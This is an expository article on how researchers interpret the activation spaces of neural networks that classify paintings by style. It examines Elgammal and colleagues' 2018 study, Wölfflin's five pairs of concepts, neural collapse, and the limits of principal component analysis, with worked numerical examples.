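# Interpreting the latent space of style classifiers through dimensionality reduction and correlation with external concepts

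## Style classifiers and the question of what they learn

A style classifier is a neural network trained to assign an image to one of a fixed set of styles, such as Baroque or Cubism. Given a photograph of a painting, it gives a probability for each style, and the most probable style is its prediction. The better networks are right about six times in ten when they choose among twenty styles. However, the output does not show which features of the image led to the prediction. A network that labels a canvas "Impressionism" may have responded to broken brushwork, a pale palette or the sailing boats on the river.

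To find out why a style classifier gives a particular answer, researchers have recorded the numbers the network computes along the way, reduced them to a few axes, and checked whether positions along those axes correspond to a familiar concept. Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018), in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, did this for networks trained on about 77,000 paintings. They compared the axes with the paintings' dates and with the theory of the Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin (1864–1945). They remark that a machine that names styles is of little interest to art historians, who want to know what distinguishes a style and how one style gives way to another.

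### From pixels to a style label

These studies use convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer below and passes new numbers up. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights (11 by 11 in the first layer of AlexNet, one of the networks in the 2018 study). The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Pooling layers then merge the responses from neighbouring places, so that filters higher up respond to wider regions of the picture. The filters are learned during training, which adjusts all the weights in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label.

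Fully connected layers follow the convolutional layers, and each of their units takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. A layer's outputs for an image are called its activations. Most networks then replace negative values with zero, but Elgammal and colleagues recorded the activations before that step, so theirs can be negative. A layer of 512 units turns a painting into 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, or latent space. Two paintings lie close together in this space when their activations are similar, whether or not a human viewer would see a resemblance.

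The final layer computes one score per style, again as a weighted sum, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With twenty styles and scores z₁ to z₂₀, the probability of style k is

exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₂₀)).

Suppose there were only three styles, and a painting scored 2 for Baroque, 1 for Rococo and 0 for Cubism. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so the classifier has to divide them between two styles when a painting has elements of both. This fits art awkwardly, because styles blend into one another and historians sometimes named them centuries later.

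During training, the network is scored only on these final probabilities, so the training objective does not directly require any order among the points beyond what lets the last layer tell the twenty groups apart. Researchers therefore find it interesting when further order appears.

The input also limits what a network can learn. Paintings range from a few square inches to hundreds of square feet, but a standard network needs every image at one fixed size. Resizing distorts the composition and loses surface texture, including much of the evidence of brushstrokes. Elgammal and colleagues acknowledge that composition and surface texture are essential to identifying style, but leave the problem unsolved.

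### Style recognition before 2018

Early studies on classifying paintings by style each used fewer than ten styles and fewer than 60 images per style. *Recognizing Image Style* (Karayev, Trentacoste and colleagues, 2013) collected 85,000 images in 25 styles from Wikipaintings, a website (later renamed WikiArt) whose community labels artworks by artist, style, genre and date.

The researchers used existing methods to turn each painting into numbers, then fitted a linear classifier that scores each style by a weighted sum of those numbers. They did not train a network on the paintings. One set of numbers came from a convolutional network trained on more than a million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Another, called MC-bit, was a string of 15,000 binary values derived from classifiers for thousands of object categories, which were built on hand-designed image features. The researchers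 compared the sets using mean average precision, which is high when the test images that belong to a style are among those with the highest scores for it.

On paintings, MC-bit, an older kind of feature, scored 0.441 and the network's activations scored 0.356, compared with 0.043 for random guessing. Combining several feature sets with detectors for people, animals, vehicles and indoor objects gave the best score, 0.473. Karayev and colleagues concluded that features from deep networks generally work best for style, but their results support this for photographs and not for paintings.

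Both sets of numbers came from object recognition, yet both carried a good deal of information about style. One explanation is that textures and edges useful for recognising objects are also useful for recognising styles. A less welcome one is that a style classifier relies on what a picture shows. Karayev and colleagues found an example of this in their photographs. Their classifier confused the "Macro" style (extreme close-ups) with the "Bright" style, apparently because so many close-ups show colourful flowers and insects. The networks of 2018 may also rely on what a picture shows, since the most accurate of them had been trained to recognise objects before they were trained on paintings.

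### WikiArt and its twenty styles

Elgammal and colleagues trained their networks on the 2015 version of WikiArt, which held 81,449 paintings by 1,119 artists, from the fifteenth century to the present. They reduced WikiArt's 27 styles to 20. They merged Pointillism into Post-Impressionism, Action Painting into Abstract Expressionism, and Analytical and Synthetic Cubism into one class. They also merged Realism with New Realism and Contemporary Realism, so that one label covers pictures made more than a century apart. They dropped Symbolism because WikiArt had attached the label to paintings of many different styles, and they describe the remaining labels as noisy too. This left 76,921 images, of which they used 85% for training, 9.5% for validation and 5.5% for testing.

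| Style | Images | Style | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Renaissance | 1,391 | Art Nouveau | 4,334 |
| High Renaissance | 1,343 | Cubism | 2,562 |
| Mannerism and Late Renaissance | 1,279 | Expressionism | 6,736 |
| Northern Renaissance | 2,552 | Fauvism | 934 |
| Baroque | 4,241 | Abstract Expressionism | 2,881 |
| Rococo | 2,089 | Color Field painting | 1,615 |
| Romanticism | 7,019 | Minimalism | 1,337 |
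| Impressionism | 13,060 | Naïve art and Primitivism | 2,405 |
| Post-Impressionism | 6,965 | Ukiyo-e | 1,167 |
| Realism | 11,528 | Pop art | 1,483 |

The twenty classes are very uneven in size. Impressionism and Realism together make up almost a third of the images, and Fauvism about 1%. A classifier that always answered "Impressionism" would be right for 17% of this collection, so 17% is a fairer baseline for judging accuracy than the 5% expected from random guessing. Ukiyo-e, the Japanese tradition of woodblock prints and paintings, is the only class from outside Western art.

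### Wölfflin's five pairs

Researchers interpret an axis by comparing it with an external concept, a property that people have defined and that the network was not trained to predict. Date is the simplest example. Wölfflin's concepts are harder to define precisely, but they concern visual form, which a network might plausibly learn from pixels.

In *Principles of Art History* (1915), Wölfflin proposed five pairs of concepts to distinguish sixteenth-century High Renaissance art from seventeenth-century Baroque art. The Renaissance term comes first in each pair. The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia reproduces an English translation of the book.

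- Linear and painterly. Linear art leads the eye along firm outlines, while painterly art plays outlines down and works in patches of light and dark. A nude by Dürer stands out from its dark background like a white silhouette. In Rembrandt the light of the body seems to come out of the darkness around it.
- Planar and recessional. Planar pictures arrange their contents in layers parallel to the surface, and recessional pictures draw the eye into depth. Palma Vecchio's Adam and Eve stand side by side as if in a relief. Tintoretto set the same couple on a diagonal that runs back towards a distant light on the horizon.
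- Closed and open form. A closed composition fits its frame and refers back to itself, and an open one looks like a piece cut from a larger scene. In Dürer's engraving of St Jerome in his study, a pillar closes the left side and a hanging pumpkin fills the upper right corner. In an interior by Pieter Janssens, the edge of the picture slices through a window and a chair.
- Multiplicity and unity. In a picture with multiplicity the parts keep some independence, and in one with unity they give way to a single dominant effect. Every figure in Dürer's woodcut of the death of the Virgin holds its own place. Rembrandt's etching of the subject sweeps the figures up in one stream of light and cloud.
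- Absolute and relative clarity. With absolute clarity the picture shows its subject completely, and its visual accents fall where the story's do. Leonardo's *Last Supper* is Wölfflin's model. Tiepolo's version leaves several disciples covered or in shadow, and Christ no longer governs the movement of the scene.

The everyday sense of these words can mislead. Wölfflin reserved "planar" for artists who had mastered depth but chose to compose in layers, so the term does not imply that a painter could not manage perspective. He also thought that both periods aimed at a unified picture and achieved it in different ways, so "multiplicity" does not mean disorder.

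The pairs also overlap. Wölfflin himself suggested that they are "five different views of one and the same thing" (quoted in Mermet 2024, *The Inner Form of Style*). In *Kunstgeschichtliche Grundbegriffe Eine Revision* (1933), he left open whether the list was complete and whether all five concepts had equal rank. According to Newall's *Painterly and Planar*, the philosopher Jason Gaiger has since argued that the last two pairs follow from the other three. A painting's scores on the five pairs are therefore unlikely to be independent measurements.

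Wölfflin's preface warns that the pairs need "continual modification" for periods outside the two centuries they describe, although he thought the scheme had proved applicable even to Japanese art. Newall points to paintings that combine traits from opposite sides of the pairs, such as Munch's *The Scream*, which is linear but recedes into depth, and Titian's late *Flaying of Marsyas*, which is painterly but planar. Such mixtures matter for the 2018 study, which applied the pairs to Western art from 1400 to 2000. In a collection limited to Wölfflin's own examples, linear pictures would nearly always be planar as well, so it would be hard to tell which property an axis corresponded to. A wider collection has more pictures with one property but not the other.

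### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between an axis and a concept is the Pearson correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. The calculation multiplies each painting's deviations from the two averages and adds up the products. To remove the units, it then divides this total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.

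Suppose four paintings from 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1800 sit at positions 1, 3, 2 and 4 on some axis, so they are in date order except that the middle two are swapped. The dates differ from their average by −150, −50, 50 and 150 years, and the positions differ from their average by −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each pair gives 225, −25, −25 and 225, which sum to 400. The squared differences sum to 50,000 for the dates and 5 for the positions, and the square root of their product, 250,000, is 500. The correlation r is therefore 400/500, or 0.8.

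If the same paintings were instead at positions 1, 2, 2 and 1, the correlation would be exactly zero, even though position would still depend on date in a regular way, rising and then falling. A low r therefore rules out only a straight-line trend. The sign of r depends on which end of the axis counts as positive, so when that choice is arbitrary, r = −0.5 is as strong a result as r = 0.5.

### The procedure and the 2018 claims

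With these pieces in place, the method of Elgammal and colleagues comes down to five steps.

1. Train the network to predict style labels. The researchers used several versions of three well-known designs, AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet.
2. Record the activations of one layer for a set of paintings. They chose a layer of 512 units just before the final classification, and two sets of paintings: 1,485 works by 60 artists from Artchive, another online collection, and 62,000 dated works from WikiArt.
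3. Reduce the 512 coordinates to a few axes. The main tool was principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular axes in order of how much of the variance (the spread of the points) each one carries.
4. Correlate each painting's position on an axis with its date, and with ratings from 1 to 5 that art historians gave to 1,000 of the Artchive paintings on each of Wölfflin's pairs.
5. Interpret the axis, by looking at which paintings lie at its ends and which concept correlates with it most.

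The networks must have trained on at least 45,000 or so of the 62,000 WikiArt paintings, because only about 11,500 of the labelled images stayed out of training and the study had set aside at most another 4,500. Artchive, by contrast, is a separate collection, but it is much smaller and has no paintings from the eighteenth century.

Elgammal and colleagues made three main claims. The first is that a few factors underlie the visual variety of styles, since ten axes or fewer held 95% of the variance in every network with the 512-unit layer. This recurred across networks and both sets of paintings, so they took it to be a property of art history rather than of a particular model. The second is that the networks arranged the paintings in a smooth chronological order, from the Renaissance to abstract and Pop art, although they were trained only on images and style labels. The third is that scientific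 methods can verify an art historian's theory of how style changes. Their evidence is that, in each network, the axis with the most variance correlated best with Wölfflin's planar/recessional pair and the next axis with his linear/painterly pair.

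## How training shapes the activation space

Elgammal and colleagues found that a few components held nearly all the variance in their activation spaces, and concluded from this that a few factors underlie the variety of styles. But where the points fall in such a space depends on the network's design, its starting weights, the list of styles and the choice of layer, as well as on the paintings. A small number of components is evidence about art only if these other influences cannot account for it.

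### The networks and the reduced layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. VGGNet has thirteen convolutional layers with small 3-by-3 filters, also followed by three fully connected ones. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's output past later layers, which makes much deeper networks practical. The study used versions with 50 and 152 layers. All three designs come from ImageNet, a contest in recognising 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, so Elgammal and colleagues replaced the final 1,000 units with 20, one for each style.

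The networks were trained in two ways. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the paintings. Fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on ImageNet and continues with the paintings.

Once a network was trained, the researchers added two fully connected layers, of 1,024 and 512 units, just before the final classification and fine-tuned the enlarged network. These reduced layers are marked "+2" in the models' names. A layer of 4,096 units is large enough for a network to separate twenty styles without placing similar paintings from different styles near each other, and the researchers wanted a smaller space that would bring such paintings together. Networks that had the extra layers from the start were typically less accurate than those that gained them after training.

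| Network | From scratch | From scratch +2 | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.1% | 47.2% | 58.2% | 58.3% |
| VGGNet | 51.6% | 55.2% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 45.0% | 48.0% | – | – |
| ResNet, 152 layers | – | – | 63.7% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning raised classification accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points when the network design stayed the same. The study gives a range of 7 to 18, but the top of that range compares a 152-layer ResNet with a 50-layer one. The starting weights also affected which visual features the networks learned. When AlexNet trains on ImageNet, its first-layer filters usually respond to edges at many angles. When it trained only on paintings, the researchers saw only a horizontal edge filter.

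With the reduced layers, accuracy stayed about the same for AlexNet, rose by roughly three points for VGGNet and the 50-layer ResNet, and fell from 63.7% to 60.2% for the 152-layer ResNet, the most accurate network in the study. Elgammal and colleagues nonetheless write that the layers "did not affect the classification accuracy". On a test set of about 4,230 paintings, the 152-layer ResNet's drop amounts to nearly 150 extra mistakes. The choice of test paintings is unlikely to explain it, since the margin of error from that source is only about one point. Variation between training runs might explain it, but we can't tell from one accuracy figure per network.

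### Are the few factors a property of art history?

The reduced layers had a much larger effect on the shape of the activation space. To measure this effect, the researchers ran principal component analysis on the Artchive paintings, counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance, and recorded how much the first two explained.

| Network | Components for 95%, before | After | Share of first two, before | After |
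|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | 201 | 9 | 21.7% | 59.6% |
| AlexNet, from scratch | 397 | 10 | 35.6% | 62.8% |
| VGGNet, fine-tuned | 55 | 7 | 49.5% | 66.9% |
| VGGNet, from scratch | 36 | 7 | 51.2% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 491 | 6 | 17.5% | 73.7% |

The researchers found similar numbers of factors for the fine-tuned AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet with reduced layers (10, 9 and 7, respectively) on the 62,000 dated WikiArt paintings. Because the counts are similar, they call the small number of factors "an intrinsic property of art history".

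The table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The paintings were the same before and after the change, yet the count fell by a factor of five in one network and eighty in another. Before the change, the counts also differed between networks, ranging from 36 to 491. They agreed only once all the networks had the same two extra layers. The networks also shared a training collection and a list of twenty styles. The comparison across networks and collections varied none of these, so any of them could have produced the agreement.

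AlexNet's accuracy barely changed, so the lost dimensions may have carried information irrelevant to style, such as details of subject matter. This supports the claim that a few dimensions are enough to separate these twenty labels as well as the networks did, but not that style consists of the nine remaining components. Almost any set of twenty categories could be separated in a few dimensions. For example, if twenty class averages are spaced evenly around a circle, a linear classifier can pick out each one using only two dimensions, because each lies furthest out in its own direction. A low count is therefore weak evidence of how many factors shaped the history of painting.

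The narrowness of the new layers does not explain the count either, since a layer of 512 units has room for 512 dimensions and the paintings occupied fewer than a dozen. The way classifiers arrange their classes during training may partly explain it.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens when training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They trained 480 networks of three designs, including VGGNet and ResNet, on seven standard image datasets with equal numbers of images per class. The activations in the last layer before classification drifted towards a simple four-part pattern, which they named neural collapse.

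- The images of each class gather at a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between every pair, as far apart as this allows.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

The arrangement of the means is called a simplex. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. In general, K classes need K − 1 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1). For twenty styles the cosine is −1/19, an angle of about 93 degrees.

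The variance of a simplex is equal in every direction, so principal component analysis would find 19 components that each hold 1/19 of it, or 5.3%. The first two would hold 10.5%, and it would take all 19 to reach 95%, since 18 would hold 94.7%. In the 2018 networks with reduced layers, six to ten components were enough to reach 95%, and the first two held 60% to 74% on the Artchive paintings. Neural collapse alone therefore does not explain the result.

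The uneven sizes of the style classes explain only part of this gap. Suppose the class means formed a perfect simplex, every painting lay exactly at its class mean, and the styles had the same proportions as in the full set of labelled images. The variance along the first two components could then be at most 0.32, the combined share of Impressionism and Realism. The total variance in the same units would be one minus the sum of the squared class shares, or 0.91, so the first two components could hold at most about 35% of the variance. On the dated WikiArt paintings, they held 43% for VGGNet, 51% for AlexNet and 67% for ResNet.

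There is also reason to doubt that the 2018 networks had collapsed. They mislabelled about four in ten test paintings, so the test paintings cannot all have been near the mean of their own style. Even a network that collapses on its training images may not collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for a ResNet trained on small photographs.

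### Why extra layers favour fewer directions

Papyan and colleagues studied the last layer of standard networks. According to later theory, networks that end in several trainable layers, as the 2018 models do, can favour fewer than K − 1 directions.

*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) analyses a simplified model of a network's last few layers, in which the activations entering those layers can take any values and weight decay penalises large weights. For four or more layers and at least six classes, the paper constructs an arrangement that achieves a better value of the training objective than neural collapse. Each class corresponds to a different pair of items from a set, and its mean activation is positive in the directions for those two items and zero in the others. Seven items make 21 pairs, so seven directions can encode 21 classes.

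They then added several fully connected layers to a small ResNet, much as Elgammal and colleagues had done, and trained the whole network on datasets with ten classes. With strong weight decay, the class means in the third added layer spanned eight or nine dimensions for small photographs and five to seven for handwritten digits. Collapse would have given ten in their version of the model. Weaker weight decay tended to increase the number of dimensions, as did wider layers in the simplified model.

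*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that depth favours fewer directions even without weight decay. Its model is linear, so each layer is a matrix. Suppose the matrix of incoming activations and the L weight matrices each have a total size of 1, spread evenly over r directions. Each direction then has a size of 1/√r in each matrix. Multiplying all L + 1 matrices gives class scores with a total size of r^(−L/2), which shrinks as r grows. In the 2018 ResNet with reduced layers, three weight matrices follow the pooling layer. With L = 3, six directions would give scores (19/6)^1.5, or about 5.6, times as large as nineteen would. Once the predictions are correct, larger scores bring the probabilities of the correct classes closer to one and so lower the training loss.

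In the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement under some symmetry assumptions uses only two dimensions, with the class means evenly spaced around a circle. The paintings in the 2018 plot for AlexNet also run around a loop, which suggests a connection. But the theorem does not determine which classes are neighbors, so it could not explain why the styles appear in historical order.

Garrod and colleagues also tested ordinary nonlinear networks by adding fully connected layers to a ResNet. The number of directions in the class scores fell with more layers and generally rose with wider ones. Networks with fewer directions tended to do worse on new images. In the 2018 results, ResNet fit that tendency, dropping to the fewest components and losing accuracy, but VGGNet dropped to seven components and gained accuracy.

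Under this theory, a count of six to ten components is much less surprising, and the number depends on the classes and layers, not on what the images show. The theory does not explain why two components dominate. In the 21-class arrangement of Súkeník and colleagues, the class means spread equally in six directions around their average, so the first two components would hold a third of the variance, about half the 2018 figures.

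The paintings may well account for some of the difference. Impressionism resembles Post-Impressionism more than it resembles Minimalism, and a network that places similar styles close together will have some long axes and some short ones. But training can exaggerate such differences. In the model of Garrod and colleagues, directions that start out slightly larger grow proportionally faster early in training if there is more than one weight matrix. A modest difference in the importance of two factors could therefore become a large difference in variance, so the first two axes' share of the variance is a poor measure of how much those factors mattered in art.

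### The choice of layer and the rectifier

The count also depends on which layer researchers measure. Súkeník and colleagues computed the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in use, for each of five added layers in a network trained on photographs. The values were 9.0, 7.5, 6.9, 7.0 and 7.7, with the lowest in the middle layer.

The 2018 activations come from before the rectifier, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This matters because the rectifier can add dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units, and the second always outputs the negative of the first. Three paintings with activations (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1) lie on a straight line. After the rectifier they are at (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which form a triangle and therefore span two dimensions instead of one.

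In the arrangement of Súkeník and colleagues, the 21 class means in the last hidden layer span seven dimensions before the rectifier and 21 after it. The final classification uses the values after the rectifier, so those are arguably the better guide to what the network relies on. In a fully collapsed network, the choice between the two would matter much less. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) notes that the class means can still form a simplex around their average when all the activations have to be positive.

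ResNet has no fully connected layers before its final classification, so its "before" figure of 491 comes from its last pooling layer, which has 2,048 units. In the standard design, that layer averages values that have already passed through a rectifier. ResNet's fall from 491 to 6 therefore reflects a change in the kind of layer as well as the added training. AlexNet's fall from 201 to 9 is a cleaner comparison because both figures come from fully connected layers.

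### Similar accuracy, different geometry

AlexNet's accuracy changed by a tenth of a point while its component count fell from 201 to 9, so test accuracy does not determine the shape of the activation space. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Persistent Convolution*, examined this in a classifier of artists. They started from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text, and fine-tuned it to tell apart works by Turner, Serebriakova and Chagall. They kept 15% of the 423 works for testing. They trained several versions that differed in how strongly the fine-tuning could change the original network.

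Every version scored between 96.9% and 100%, a difference of at most two test works. To compare the spaces, Ashoff and Rodu grew a neighbourhood around each point and recorded the distances at which separate groups merged. With stronger fine-tuning, the spaces looked less like a structureless cloud and more like three separate clusters. But a range of moderate settings produced a different structure, which the researchers could not explain.

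In another experiment, they trained five small networks to name six shapes: a point, a line, a triangle, a square, a pentagon and a circle. They made 312 images in which each shape gradually turns into the next, and the circle turns back into the point. A network trained only on images close to the pure shapes arranged the full set in a smooth loop. A network trained on the whole range, including the ambiguous cases, gathered the shapes into tighter clusters. Their accuracies were 100% and 96.8%, respectively.

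Both experiments were small and used easy tasks, and neither involved styles. Still, the shapes did change gradually, and whether this was clear in the activation space depended on the training images. A smooth sequence in an activation space can therefore correspond to a real pattern in the images, and that pattern may exist even if the sequence is missing from another, equally accurate network.

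### Controls the 2018 study lacks

The simplest missing control is an untrained network. Even with random weights, a network produces activations that vary with basic properties of a painting, such as colour and contrast. If the main axes of these activations correlated with date or one of Wölfflin's pairs, training on styles could not be the reason. Testing the ImageNet versions before they were trained on paintings would show how much of the correlation came from training to recognise objects.

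Another control is to shuffle the style labels at random and train again. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes such a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that were large enough memorised the random labels and still showed neural collapse, so the pattern does not require meaningful classes. If networks trained on shuffled styles also needed fewer than ten components, the small number could not be a discovery about art history. If they needed many more, the original claim would be more credible.

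Four of the twenty classes cover the Renaissance, while a single class covers all of Cubism. Changing the list of classes would show how much the layout depends on these human choices. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, changed the classes in CIFAR-10. They either merged the ten classes into five pairs of unrelated categories, such as airplanes with dogs, or split each class at random to make twenty. At one stage of training, the activations formed ten clusters that followed the real categories in the images, but later they formed five or twenty clusters that followed the labels.

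However, each of the five merged clusters still contained two smaller groups, which Yang and colleagues used to reconstruct the original ten classes. A simple classifier trained on the reconstructed labels classified 93% of test images correctly. This supports the idea that a style classifier retains visual relationships that its labels don't encode. It also suggests that the axes with the most variance may be a poor place to look for those relationships, because in this experiment the labels determined the large distances between clusters, while small variation within clusters separated the hidden categories.

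*Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026) found that a linear classifier on top of a frozen network outperformed a fine-tuned one on WikiArt. A frozen network's weights don't change, so the style labels train only the linear classifier and cannot alter the activation space. Any historical order in that space must come from the images or from the network's earlier training. CLIP's earlier training included text, which may have mentioned artists and periods. DINO, another network in the comparison, learned from images without labels, so it provides a stricter test of whether images alone can produce historical order.

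Elgammal and colleagues describe their training-test split only by the percentage of images in each set. If works by the same painter appear in both sets, a network can name the style correctly by recognising the painter. *Style or Signature?* (2026) controls for this by evaluating frozen networks with artist-disjoint sets, in which no artist appears in both.

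## Linear reduction with principal and independent components

Elgammal and colleagues used two linear methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), to reduce each painting's 512 activations to a few axes. In both, a painting's position on an axis is a weighted sum of its activations. PCA chooses the weights so that positions along the axis vary as much as possible, while ICA makes the axes as independent of one another as possible. Neither criterion has anything to do with art, so an axis can meet it without matching any concept.

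### Principal component analysis

Suppose a layer has only two units, and four paintings have the activations (8, 5), (6, 7), (2, 3) and (4, 1). PCA takes four steps.

1. Centre the activations. The two units average 5 and 4, and subtracting these averages leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3).
2. Form the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance, the average squared deviation, which is (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5 for both units. The other entries hold the average product of the two deviations, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The matrix is [[5, 3], [3, 5]], and the positive 3 means that the two units tend to rise together.
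3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so the eigenvalue is 8. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalue is 2.
4. Project the paintings. Dividing each eigenvector by √2 gives it a length of one, and its entries then serve as the weights. The first painting's position is (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 on the first axis and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 on the second.

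Statisticians call these positions scores. On the first axis the four scores are 2.83, 2.83, −2.83 and −2.83, and their variance is 8, the same as that axis's eigenvalue. The two eigenvalues add up to 10, so the first axis retains 80% of the variance. Reaching 95% requires both axes. With 512 units the matrix has 512 rows and columns, but the steps are the same.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show why the principal axes are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix S. For a list of weights a, the scores have variance aᵀSa. Scaling up the weights would always increase this variance, so the squared weights have to sum to one. Maximising the variance under that condition gives Sa = λa, so a is an eigenvector of S and the variance is its eigenvalue λ. The first axis is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later axis has the most variance possible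 among those whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first axis accounted for 78.8% of the variance and gave all nine measurements weights of the same sign, so it represented overall size. The second accounted for 16.7% and contrasted the lengths with the heights and widths, which is an aspect of shape. The weights were enough to interpret these axes because each measurement already had a meaning. A style classifier's 512 units have no such meanings, so the weights do not help interpret its axes.

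The result also depends on the scale of each unit. A unit whose activations range from −50 to 50 contributes far more variance than one whose activations range from −1 to 1, even if the final layer gives the second unit a much larger weight. Researchers can equalize the scales by dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation, but then they often need more components to reach the same share of the variance. Elgammal and colleagues do not mention this step.

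### Why an axis need not match a concept

The sign of an axis is arbitrary. If (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8, so is (−1, −1), and switching between them only reverses the signs of the scores. Whether planar paintings lie on the right of a plot and recessional ones on the left, or the other way round, therefore has no meaning. Two networks whose first axes run in opposite directions may have arranged the paintings in the same way.

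The direction of an axis can be arbitrary too. If the covariance matrix were [[5, 0], [0, 5]], the variance would be 5 in every direction, and any two perpendicular lines would be equally good principal axes. In real data, the variances along two principal axes are never exactly equal, but when they are close, a slightly different sample of paintings could rotate the axes a long way.

Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, worked out how close two neighbouring eigenvalues can be before it is simpler to treat them as equal. Their measure is the relative gap, the difference divided by the larger eigenvalue. For n data points, the threshold is

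2 × (1 − n^(2/n) + n^(1/n) × √(n^(2/n) − 1)).

This comes to 21% for 1,000 points, about 18% for the 1,485 Artchive paintings and about 4% for the 62,000 from WikiArt. The formula assumes independent points from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. But paintings by the same artist resemble one another, so 1,485 works by 60 artists carry less information than 1,485 unrelated works, and the right threshold for Artchive is probably higher.

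This matters most for the smaller components. In the fine-tuned AlexNet with reduced layers, the third to ninth components together accounted for about 35% of the variance on the Artchive paintings. For every gap among them to exceed 18%, the third would have to account for at least 8.5% and the ninth for less than 3%. Elgammal and colleagues interpret the fourth and fifth as separating Renaissance from Baroque art. If those two have similar eigenvalues, the plane they span may be stable while the axes are not. Szwagier and Pennec recommend interpreting the whole plane in such cases, or rotating the axes within it to make them easier to interpret.

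PCA also forces its axes to be perpendicular, but the directions that correspond to concepts may not be. Suppose property A moves a painting's point along the direction (1, 0), and property B moves it along (0.71, 0.71), which is 45 degrees away. Each property is +1 in half of the paintings and −1 in the other half, and the two are unrelated. The covariance matrix is [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], with eigenvalues of 1.71 and 0.29. The first axis lies at 22.5 degrees, halfway between A and B. Ignoring signs, each axis has a correlation of 0.71 with both A and B. A researcher who tested only A would find a strong correlation and might name the first axis after it, although the axis correlates equally with B.

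Principal component analysis assumes that large variances reflect important structure, which *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a counterexample in *Representation biases*. A small network was trained to output two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and was always right about both on new data. In the layer before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and hardly any sign of the complicated one.

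Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Training the network on the complicated feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features that were more common in the training data also gained variance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks. In a style classifier, an easily learned property such as overall colour could therefore dominate the first axis, while a property that is harder to compute, such as how the figures relate to one another, could account for very little variance. The 95% cut-off could even exclude such a property, because it discards 5% of the variance, about as much as the complicated feature accounted for in this experiment.

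### How the choice of paintings changes the axes

The order of the axes depends on which paintings are in the sample, because variance is calculated over the sample. Suppose the network encodes two properties, A and B, in perpendicular directions. A is +2 in every modern painting and −2 in every older one, while B is unrelated to period and has a variance of 1. If half of the paintings are modern, A has a variance of 4 and is the first axis, with 80% of the total variance.

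If we add modern paintings until there are 30 for every older one, almost all the paintings have the same value of A, so its variance falls to 16 × (30/31) × (1/31), or 0.5. B becomes the first axis, with 67% of the total variance. The switch happens at a ratio of about 14 to 1. The network and its activations for each painting don't change.

Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, made a similar point with colours. He represented red, green, blue and black by the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so black is equally far from the other three. With equal numbers of each colour, a plot of the first two components keeps these distances equal and puts black in the middle. With 10 red points, 10 green, 5 blue and 200 black, black appears closest to blue. Blue is the rarest colour, so the difference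 between blue and black accounts for the least variance and falls mostly on the third component, which the plot leaves out.

Elhaik concludes that tens of thousands of genetic studies need re-evaluation. One can accept the mechanism without going that far, and *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* also derives the same mechanism mathematically for uneven samples of populations. In a plot of paintings, a rare style could likewise appear to merge with a common one because the plot omits the later axis that separates them.

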